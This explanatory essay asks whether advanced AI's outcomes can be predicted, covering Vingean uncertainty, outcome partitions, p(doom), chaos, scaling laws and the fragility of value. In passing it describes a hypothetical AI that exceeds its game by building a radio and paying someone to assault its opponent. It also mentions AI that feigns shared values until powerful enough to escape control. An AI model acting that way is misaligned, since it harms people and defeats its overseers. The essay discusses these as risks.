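# Can the outcome of advanced AI be predicted? Unpredictability, the size of the outcome space, and what forecasters do about it

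## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The unpredictability of advanced AI is the idea that people cannot foresee what a system much smarter than themselves would do. It usually concerns superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, which nobody has built yet. The idea is used by people who expect AI to end in disaster, people who think the danger is speculative, and people who think nobody should put a probability on disaster.

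Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distinguished a weaker and a stronger version of the claim in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The weaker version is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The stronger version is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such minds appear is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky attributed the stronger version to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and placed himself in a different school.

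For decades this was a question about a distant future, but that future looks closer in late 2026. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists recent feats of AI systems, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system would be at or near the threshold of superintelligence, although Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence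 more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of people.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics that might be "quite unforeseen". He worried that even a machine no smarter than its makers could act so fast that people might work out what it was doing only long after it had finished.

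The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of a runaway process. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of further improvement. He thought this would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. In the 1960s he named the starting point the "ultraintelligent machine" and called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

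Vinge, a fiction writer, once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge (1993) generalized from this experience in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, arguing that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, traces the expectation of runaway growth that people can barely understand from Vinge to popular books of the 2020s.

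Much of the later debate depends on a distinction Yudkowsky drew in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), where he described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" in intelligent behavior. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. Yampolskiy granted that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He also collected early replies to Vinge, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

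### Four things "the outcome" can mean

These writers were not all discussing the same thing. Wiener and Yampolskiy wrote about a machine's actions, Vinge about the whole shape of the future, and Good about whether it would turn out well. People use "the outcome" for any of these, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing. It helps to keep four meanings apart:

- **The single action:** what the system does at one moment.
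- **The path:** the whole sequence of actions and events.
- **The end state:** the condition the world is in when the process has run its course.
- **The value of the end state:** how good that condition is for the people asking.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an everyday example of predicting an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. You are visiting a strange city, and a local friend drives you to the airport. At each intersection, you have no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on. With ten intersections and three choices at each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. Yet you are nearly certain that you will end up at the airport, and you were nearly certain before you got into the car. You would be just as confident if your friend lived in another part of town and had to make different turns. You only need to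 know that your friend wants you to catch your flight and can find the way.

In this example you can expect the end state to be good for you, because your friend wants what you want. If an equally good driver were heading for an appointment across town, the drive would be just as purposeful, but you would miss your flight. If you ask your friend to pick somewhere nice for dinner, you can't name the restaurant in advance, but you can be fairly sure of eating well. So the value of an end state is sometimes easier to predict than the end state itself, and sometimes harder, depending on what you know about the driver's aims.

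Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure that it will achieve its aims. Because actions and end states can differ in how predictable they are, showing that a superintelligence's actions are unpredictable does not establish anything about whether people would be alive afterwards, or whether they would be glad to be.

### Outcome space, partition and prior

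Assigning probabilities to the future requires first saying what the possibilities are. The outcome space is the set of all the ways the future could turn out, described at any chosen level of detail. For a chess game, it could be every possible final position. There are too many of those to consider one at a time, so people group them. For a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Yudkowsky uses the groups "Kasparov wins", "draw" and "the other player wins". This grouping is a partition, meaning that its categories do not overlap and together cover the whole outcome space. Someone who believes Kasparov is the better player puts more probability on "Kasparov wins", but has no opinion about which of the vast number of winning positions will occur.

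The rules of chess define those three categories, but for the future of AI people have to make up their own. Good's choice between utopia and extermination is not a partition, because it leaves out a world where people muddle along. Vinge did better in a mailing-list message collected in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He wrote that the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted", but he still divided the future into three categories: no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", where superhuman intelligence arrives abruptly or gradually. He also ranked some more specific scenarios by likelihood, putting a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first and a failure to get beyond the limits of software engineering second. However, his partition sorts futures mainly by speed, and each category includes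 both good and terrible ones, so it is not much help to somebody who wants to know whether people survive.

The question could instead be whether people will control their own future in the year 2100. A two-way partition is "yes" and "no". A five-way partition might split "yes" into three categories (people are worse off than today, about as well off, or much better off) and "no" into two (people are extinct, or alive but permanently out of control). A hundred-way partition might keep the three versions of "yes" and split the two versions of "no" into 97, according to what killed everyone or what kind of system is in charge. The last column below is for someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that people keep control, a figure invented for the example.

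| Partition | Categories where people keep control | Share of all categories | Probability that people keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 1 of 2 | 50% | 70% |
| Five categories | 3 of 5 | 60% | 70% |
| A hundred categories | 3 of 100 | 3% | 70% |

Every row describes the same future using different categories. An optimist could keep the two versions of "no", split "yes" into 98, and get a share of 98%. The probability of "yes" stays at 70% because the probabilities of the smaller categories have to add up to the probability of the larger one they came from. The three versions of "yes" might get 10%, 25% and 35%. In the hundred-way partition, the other 30% is spread over 97 categories, an average of about 0.3% each. This doesn't explain where the 70% should come from, and whether counting categories can ever supply such a figure is one of the main disputes about AI risk.

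The 70% is a prior if the person held it before taking in the specific evidence at hand. For example, in August 2026 the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Then METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a factor of 1.7, and they moved their predicted dates earlier. Their August figures already reflected everything the forecasters had learned up to August, but were still priors with respect to METR's estimate, because a probability is a prior only in relation to particular evidence.

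### P(doom)

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. But people use the term for several different events, so a figure means little unless they say which one they mean.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI is about 50%. He says that he is not claiming precision and that the number reflects how many basic debates remain unresolved. His estimate covers only death, so including futures where people survive without control could only raise it or leave it unchanged. It also has no end date, whereas the departing Anthropic safety researcher in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (September 2026) was talking about the next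 ten years. Because the time spans differ, one person could consistently hold both estimates.

Estimates of p(doom) also differ in whether they are conditional on superintelligence being built. In a paper discussed in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner distinguish the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century from the chance of extinction following the arrival of superintelligent AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone before the century is out. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the overall chance of extinction from AI this century is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. That person could honestly give either 30% or 50% as their p(doom).

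### Three conclusions people draw

Some people conclude that because advanced AI is unpredictable, we should expect the worst. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school whose members think it impossible to predict precisely what would happen once a superintelligence escaped human control, but who tend to forecast that human life would not survive. They regard the path as unknowable but the value of the end state as fairly clear. The commentator Cook (2026) reasons similarly in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, writing that by definition no one will have any idea what a superintelligence can do, and that it seems wise to assume it will care about us no more than we care about ants or spiders.

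Three days before Cook's post, Kornetzke (2026) started from much the same premise in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* and reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that extermination does not simply follow from a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity, because the superintelligence would have strategies we probably cannot imagine and might negotiate, make itself indispensable or leave Earth. Kornetzke still shares many of the fears about AI. Others, of whom the economist Tyler Cowen is probably the best known, go further and conclude that the danger is too speculative to justify drastic action. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he holds that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom over a risk that is far from certain.

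The remaining conclusion is that nobody should offer a number, or at least not rely on one. Genewein and colleagues come close to this when they discuss the pace of AI progress. They write that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that the mean or median forecast may not be very informative for decisions. They roughly estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Over a decade, that multiplies it by ten billion. If the true rate is fivefold, the decade's growth is about a thousand times smaller. Irving has similar doubts about precision, but he still gives his 50% and argues that AI development should be paused now.

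## Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict when its success is not

All three conclusions start from the premise that people cannot foresee what a much smarter system would do. The usual argument for this premise comes from chess. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could have played them yourself and beaten Kasparov too. So if you aren't good enough at chess to beat him, you can't always predict Deep Blue's moves. This was also true of Deep Blue's programmers, who had to give up knowing what it would play in order to build a machine that played better than they did.

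*Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule covers only moves, so Deep Blue's programmers could still know that it would try to win, because they had written the criterion by which it ranked positions. As they improved it, they could be less sure of its next move and more sure of the result, a combination called Vingean uncertainty. The principle also means that anyone who builds an agent smarter than themselves, including an AI that designs its own successor, has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do.

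A system can have predictable results and unpredictable actions without being intelligent. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat responds to whatever pushes the temperature away from 20°C. People understand completely how a thermostat does this, but most of us know only that Kasparov has beaten nearly everyone he has played, so we rely on his record when we predict that he will win.

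### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment shows how strange it is to be sure of the result and unsure of the moves. Suppose Deep Blue is playing White in a chess game, with 20 legal first moves. If you have no idea which one it will choose, you can give each a probability of 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it also has 20 legal moves on every later turn, and you keep giving each one 5%. Your forecasts will be well calibrated, meaning that moves you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time, because Deep Blue plays exactly one of the 20 each turn.

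Imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks every move by drawing at random from your forecast, which in this case means rolling a 20-sided die. You would give each of the 20 moves a 5% chance whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue was playing. But you expect Deep Blue to beat a grandmaster and RandomBlue to lose to a beginner.

Suppose that in every position, 5 of the 20 moves are sound and the other 15 are blunders, and you can't tell which are which. Deep Blue always plays a sound move. RandomBlue does so a quarter of the time, so its chance of getting through a 40-move game without a blunder is (1/4)⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. You give any particular move the same probability for both players. But your list of percentages leaves out your belief that Deep Blue picks moves because they are good, and that belief is why you expect different results.

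This belief also changes how you should react to a surprise. Suppose you know a little chess and think there is only a 1% chance of a queen sacrifice on the next move. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, you conclude that the die landed on a terrible move. If Deep Blue does, you conclude that it saw something you missed, and you become more confident that it will win. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes this point about Stockfish 17, a modern chess program. You know the rules of chess but can't work out all their consequences, so when a stronger player's move surprises you, you learn about one you hadn't worked out.

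With unlimited computing power, you could not hold both beliefs. The probability of a whole game is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A player's probability of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the games in which it wins. So if you give two players the same probabilities for every move in every position, and they face the same opponent, you must also give them the same chance of winning. If you could compute the sum, you would find that the 5% forecasts imply a crushing defeat for Deep Blue, which conflicts with its record, and you would have to change them. You might work out which five moves were sound in each position and give those 20% each, so that a player choosing moves at random with these probabilities would never blunder.

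In practice, nobody can calculate the chance of a win by adding up the probabilities of every winning sequence of moves. If Deep Blue makes 40 moves with 20 options each time, there are 20⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁵², before counting the opponent's replies. People therefore forecast the moves and the result separately, from different evidence.

### Does predicting a decision take equal ability?

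Yampolskiy's proof that superintelligence is unpredictable has the same structure as the argument about Deep Blue. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Then the person can make the same decisions, and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

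The proof rules out predicting every decision correctly, but it doesn't establish how many a person would get wrong. Many of a chess champion's moves are easy to predict. For example, a player whose queen is taken will usually take the opponent's queen if they can. The proof would still hold if a forecaster got 95 out of 100 moves right and missed the five that won the game. Yampolskiy's only claim about statistical prediction is that there is a limit to how accurate it can be.

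He also suggests a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. But you can't infer a large gap from surprise alone, because RandomBlue is very hard to predict and has no intelligence at all. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. The classic case is an agent smarter than people, but a system that is worse than people overall can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people rarely consider. According to the article, most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things can be seen this way.

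It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's principle objected that you could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing its computations by hand, though the reader conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. But the reader is right that the principle depends on limits of time and equipment. The article itself says that the programmers lose the ability to predict moves "without machine aid".

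A copy of the system would be a better aid than pencil and paper. If neither version used any randomness, you could give the copy exactly the same inputs and learn each decision in advance without being smart at all. This is a limited exception to the proof, because you would be relying on a second superintelligence to do the thinking, and you would need to know in advance what the first one was going to encounter. That is easy in chess, where the input is a board position, but much harder for a system that deals with millions of people.

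Checking a decision is often easier than coming up with it. You may not be able to find a checkmate in four moves, but you can follow one once you're shown it. People can only check a proposal after the system makes it, so checking doesn't help them predict it. It can still help them decide whether to let the system go ahead, if they know enough to judge the proposal. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where they don't. Somebody in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand running cold river water over its surfaces. If you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they couldn't recognize it as a better solution, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

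### Two results from computer science

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem (1953), by which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behavior, such as producing a particular output. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. We can take any program that never prints "done" and add an instruction to print "done" when it finishes. A procedure that could tell whether the new program ever prints "done" could then also tell whether the original program ever stops.

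The theorem is a serious obstacle to building a universal safety checker that always gives the right verdict on any AI system. But it is a poor argument that smart systems in particular are unpredictable, since it applies just as much to stupid programs. It also leaves open whether people can predict the behavior of one specific program, or of a class of programs designed to be easy to analyze. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely from its source code. Nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network, but that is due to the nature of neural networks and the current state of research, and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

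Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, the mathematician Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. But he reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found some irreducible systems that become predictable when described more coarsely. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and could build a simpler automaton that reproduced the original's large-scale behavior while ignoring the small-scale details. So even if the exact state of a process can't be predicted without running it, the features people care about may be predictable, depending on the process.

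### What you need to know to predict success

To forecast that Deep Blue will win, you need to know what it is trying to do, that it is good enough to do it against this opponent, and that greater skill makes winning more likely in this game.

Skill beyond a low level barely helps in tic-tac-toe. A superintelligence could at best draw against a person who knew the basic strategy, because that person would already be playing perfectly. But this limit holds only if the system can only make legal moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe system that manipulates its own transistors to make a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face. The example is silly, but every computer is part of the real world, which offers many more options than the game it is running.

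Chaotic systems limit skill in a different way. Small errors grow exponentially, so even a very precise measurement soon stops being useful. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through an idealized game in which a ball bounces between three round disks of radius R = 2 centimeters, spaced L = 5 centimeters apart. If you misjudge the ball's sideways position by a small amount d, it hits the disk where the surface is tilted differently by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that error, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2d/R. When the ball reaches the next disk, its position is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is five times the original error.

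If the initial error is the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹², to 2.4 centimeters. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so you no longer know whether the ball will hit the next disk. With equipment a thousand times less precise, you could predict about eight bounces, so a thousandfold improvement in precision adds about four. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone, including a superintelligence, from going much further.

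*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. It suggests that parts of human behavior may be inherently unpredictable too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. However, it adds that it is often possible to predict a chaotic system's statistics even when nobody can predict the system in detail. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) links chaos to a second limit, Gödel's theorem that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth expressible in it. Both limits apply to the AI as well as to the people trying to predict it.

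*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument would also rule out human planning, yet humans plan in the same chaotic world. An agent can also sometimes remove the chaos instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can keep it upright. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and according to the post, there is no good reason to believe they have.

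The way professionals play pinball suggests that the reply is mostly right. According to AI Impacts, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the board. Chaos stops an agent only if every route to its goal passes through a chaotic process.

The most important condition for predicting the outcome is knowing the agent's aim. Suppose a chess program might be trying either to win or to lose. Let p be the probability that it is trying to win, and a the probability that it gets whichever result it is trying for. Ignoring draws, the probability that it wins is pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). If p is 70%, a mediocre program with a = 60% wins 54% of the time, and an excellent one with a = 99% wins 69.6% of the time. As the program improves, your forecast approaches 70% but goes no higher, because more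 skill makes the program nearly certain to achieve its aim without giving you any information about what that aim is.

In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy collected, Bostrom was optimistic about filling this gap. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences and can influence their values, so one might predict the future by working out which values the most influential people will hold at the time. This works only if the creators succeed in giving their systems the values they intend. In the same debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested more modestly that the laws of physics exclude some futures whatever anyone wants.

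### A proof with steps nobody foresaw

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, offers a recent test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

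McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no human has read the whole proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Even the proof's general character seems to have been a surprise. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that solving a problem like this would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that no new kind of mathematics is apparent so far, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search. Zador is not a mathematician, and experts have only begun to study the proof, so this assessment may change.

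People could still confirm within a day that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers accepted the argument, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the independent checkers took less than half an hour.

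This case clearly shows people confirming a result without being able to foresee, or even follow, the steps, but it is a weaker example of predicting success. Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, but few expected AI to help prove it in 2026. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes this one, by the end of the year. They knew the aim, and mathematics rewards skill, but they didn't know that the AI was good enough. The checks also required an exact statement of the goal before the proof arrived, and nobody has a comparable statement of what would make the future go well.

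### Smooth losses and uneven abilities

Scaling laws make an AI system's performance partly predictable. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this on average. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. When computing power C was allocated optimally, loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times as much computing power reduced loss by about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

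You can't tell from a model's loss what it will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) responded that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If a model's accuracy on each part rises gradually from 50% to 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its score jumps from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

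Their explanation helps explain some jumps, but it doesn't make every ability predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The Riemann proof also leaves open how well today's systems can do other kinds of tasks. Williams suggests that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

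## Why good outcomes might be a small part of what is possible

Knowing that an agent is skilled doesn't tell you whether you will like the result, which also depends on the agent's aim. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think they can forecast a bad result from superintelligence without knowing its aim, because very few aims would suit people. They made this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and summarize it in *Are you just pessimistic?*, an article on the book's website. They argue that researchers will probably succeed at some point in building AIs far smarter than any human, but that current methods give people very little ability to choose what kind of future those AIs steer toward. They think most of the many possible directions aren't good.

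To show why they give hopeful stories so little weight, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone forecasting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. People could write many stories in which this happens and many in which it doesn't. You would still reject the forecast, rather than conclude that the truth was somewhere in the middle, because something so specific won't happen unless the dominant forces in the world are working toward it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that stories in which superintelligence turns out well are specific in the same way.

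Even if good futures are a small part of what is possible, they are not necessarily unlikely, because nearly everybody wants one. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, makes this point with two examples. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Evolution also produced wings more than once, so a process can reach a narrow target even if nobody wants the result. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that narrow targets can be reached. They think humanity could put itself in a position to build superintelligence safely if it took much more time, but that developers who rush can't aim well enough. Their argument therefore depends on both how small the target is and how badly developers aim.

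### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky uses the word "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds like a bold forecast but only denies a very specific one, such as "There won't be exactly eight purple whales". In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he describes a man who told a reporter that his odds of winning the lottery were fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". If the lottery draws six numbers from 45, there are 8,145,060 possible draws, and the man's ticket matches one of them. You can tell him he won't win without knowing anything about him or the machine. He applied the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities you can't tell apart, to "win" and "lose" when he should have applied it to the draws.

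Yudkowsky gave "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" as another antiprediction. He meant only that humor is one small region in the space of possible minds, though the sentence sounds like a claim to know something about aliens. A reader objected that useful traits may arise repeatedly. Rhyme, for instance, seems like a human quirk, but it makes poems easier to remember, so other creatures with similar memories might invent it too. Another reader replied that few kinds of mind would benefit from humor. They were arguing about what produces minds, and the size of the space can't settle that question.

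People can also easily claim more than an antiprediction supports. In a calculation he called "pretty naive", Yudkowsky suggested that if an AI improves itself explosively, it will probably take fewer than 10¹⁵ or more than 10¹⁹ consecutive operations. He reasoned that the range between those numbers is narrow on a logarithmic scale running from the shortest meaningful time to the age of the universe. On a two-gigahertz processor, they come to about six days and 160 years. If you accept the scale, "less than a week or more than a century" is an antiprediction, but to narrow it to "less than a week" he needed a separate argument, that a faster AI would overtake a slow one.

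The claim that AI will not produce a good future is an ordinary forecast and needs evidence like any other. It would be an antiprediction if good futures were as rare as winning lottery tickets and AI's aims were as unrelated to human wishes as the draw is to your ticket. But lottery draws are designed to be independent of the tickets, while developers train AI systems to do what people want. Developers may fail, but knowing whether they will requires evidence about training.

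"AI will kill everyone" is even further from being an antiprediction, because it picks out one kind of bad future, but it could still be likely. A prediction that there will be exactly zero whales is as specific as a prediction of exactly eight, but it is much more likely to be right, because many different disasters lead to zero and extinction is permanent. Anyone who forecasts human extinction needs a similar reason to think that many paths would end there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem an AI might have.

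### The fragility of value

The main reason to think good futures are rare comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he argued that a good future needs many things at once and that losing just one of them can spoil it. A mind that had almost all human values but wasn't bothered by repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might have those feelings forever without discovering anything or loving anyone. Another might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't certain that this was possible. He thought that more than one such omission would be this disastrous, but not that all of them would be.

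These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the one about repetition to happen. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that engineers who could give an AI every human value except a love of novelty could almost certainly also stop it from acting on its own before they had finished.

A good future that requires many things to go right could be unlikely even if each of them is likely. Suppose it needs ten features, each with a 90% chance of turning out right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty features, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

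If the features are perfectly correlated, either all of them turn out right or none do. The chance of a good future is then 90%, whether it needs ten features or fifty.

The truth could easily be somewhere in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers find a training method that works well. If they do, each feature has a 99% chance, and if they don't, each has a 54% chance. Every feature still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of getting all ten is now 72%, and the chance of getting all fifty is 48%, more than ninety times what it was when the features were independent.

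The pessimistic version therefore depends mostly on the assumption of independence, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The same developers would use the same methods to give an AI all of its values, so they would probably get many right together or many wrong together. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that nobody has to list human desires and install them one at a time. In principle, developers could build an AI motivated to do what people mean, which would cover all the features at once. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a pipe dream with current methods, because developers grow AI systems through training and can't see what they have made. If they are right, a bad future is likely because people would fail at one very hard task, and the number of things people value would have little to do with it.

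### Near misses

Developers could also get a value slightly wrong without leaving it out. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples are little evidence about such small errors. Human faces could equally be called fragile, because a face with no nose doesn't look like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, and you might likewise leave out boredom if you tried to write down human values from memory. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before people saw how much deep learning systems can pick up from examples.

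Grace also points out that "human values" covers a range, since people disagree with each other and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. If an AI's values fell within that range, you should expect a future it controlled to be no worse than one controlled by another human. There is also a range, arguably larger, of agents with bad values whose incentives keep them in line. Most of the time, even particularly evil people don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. So the case for a bad outcome has to show that an AI's values will be too far off, not just imperfect, and nobody knows how far that is.

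Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work deals with some of Grace's points and that the rest disappear if you change the original argument slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares respond more specifically to the idea of a near miss. They write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It might behave well today for reasons that no longer apply once it is smarter and has far more options.

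The example of faces supports part of each side's argument. An image generator produces typical faces, so its output resembles the photographs it learned from. A superintelligence with goals would look for the future that best fits its values, and that future might resemble nothing in its training. A small error in the values could then make a big difference. Grace has good evidence that AI systems can learn a complicated human concept, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a powerful system pushes that concept to an extreme. She also acknowledges that training could accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share our values, and its real values could be almost anything.

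Developers, customers and lawmakers push against systems that behave badly, which makes acceptable results more common than they would be by chance. If AIs that pursue a goal relentlessly tend to cause trouble for their users, companies have a reason to sell less relentless ones. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. However, customers and courts mostly respond to behavior they can see, so they can reject a system that harms people now but not one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do without them. Grace expects incentives to work on fewer kinds of values as agents become more capable. She also expects companies to build systems that are more goal-driven than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the user.

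### Many different good futures

A good future doesn't have to look like the present or even contain people like us. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and took our place, since humans aren't necessarily the final form of intelligent life. If many very different civilizations would be worth having, good outcomes might be a much larger part of what is possible than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

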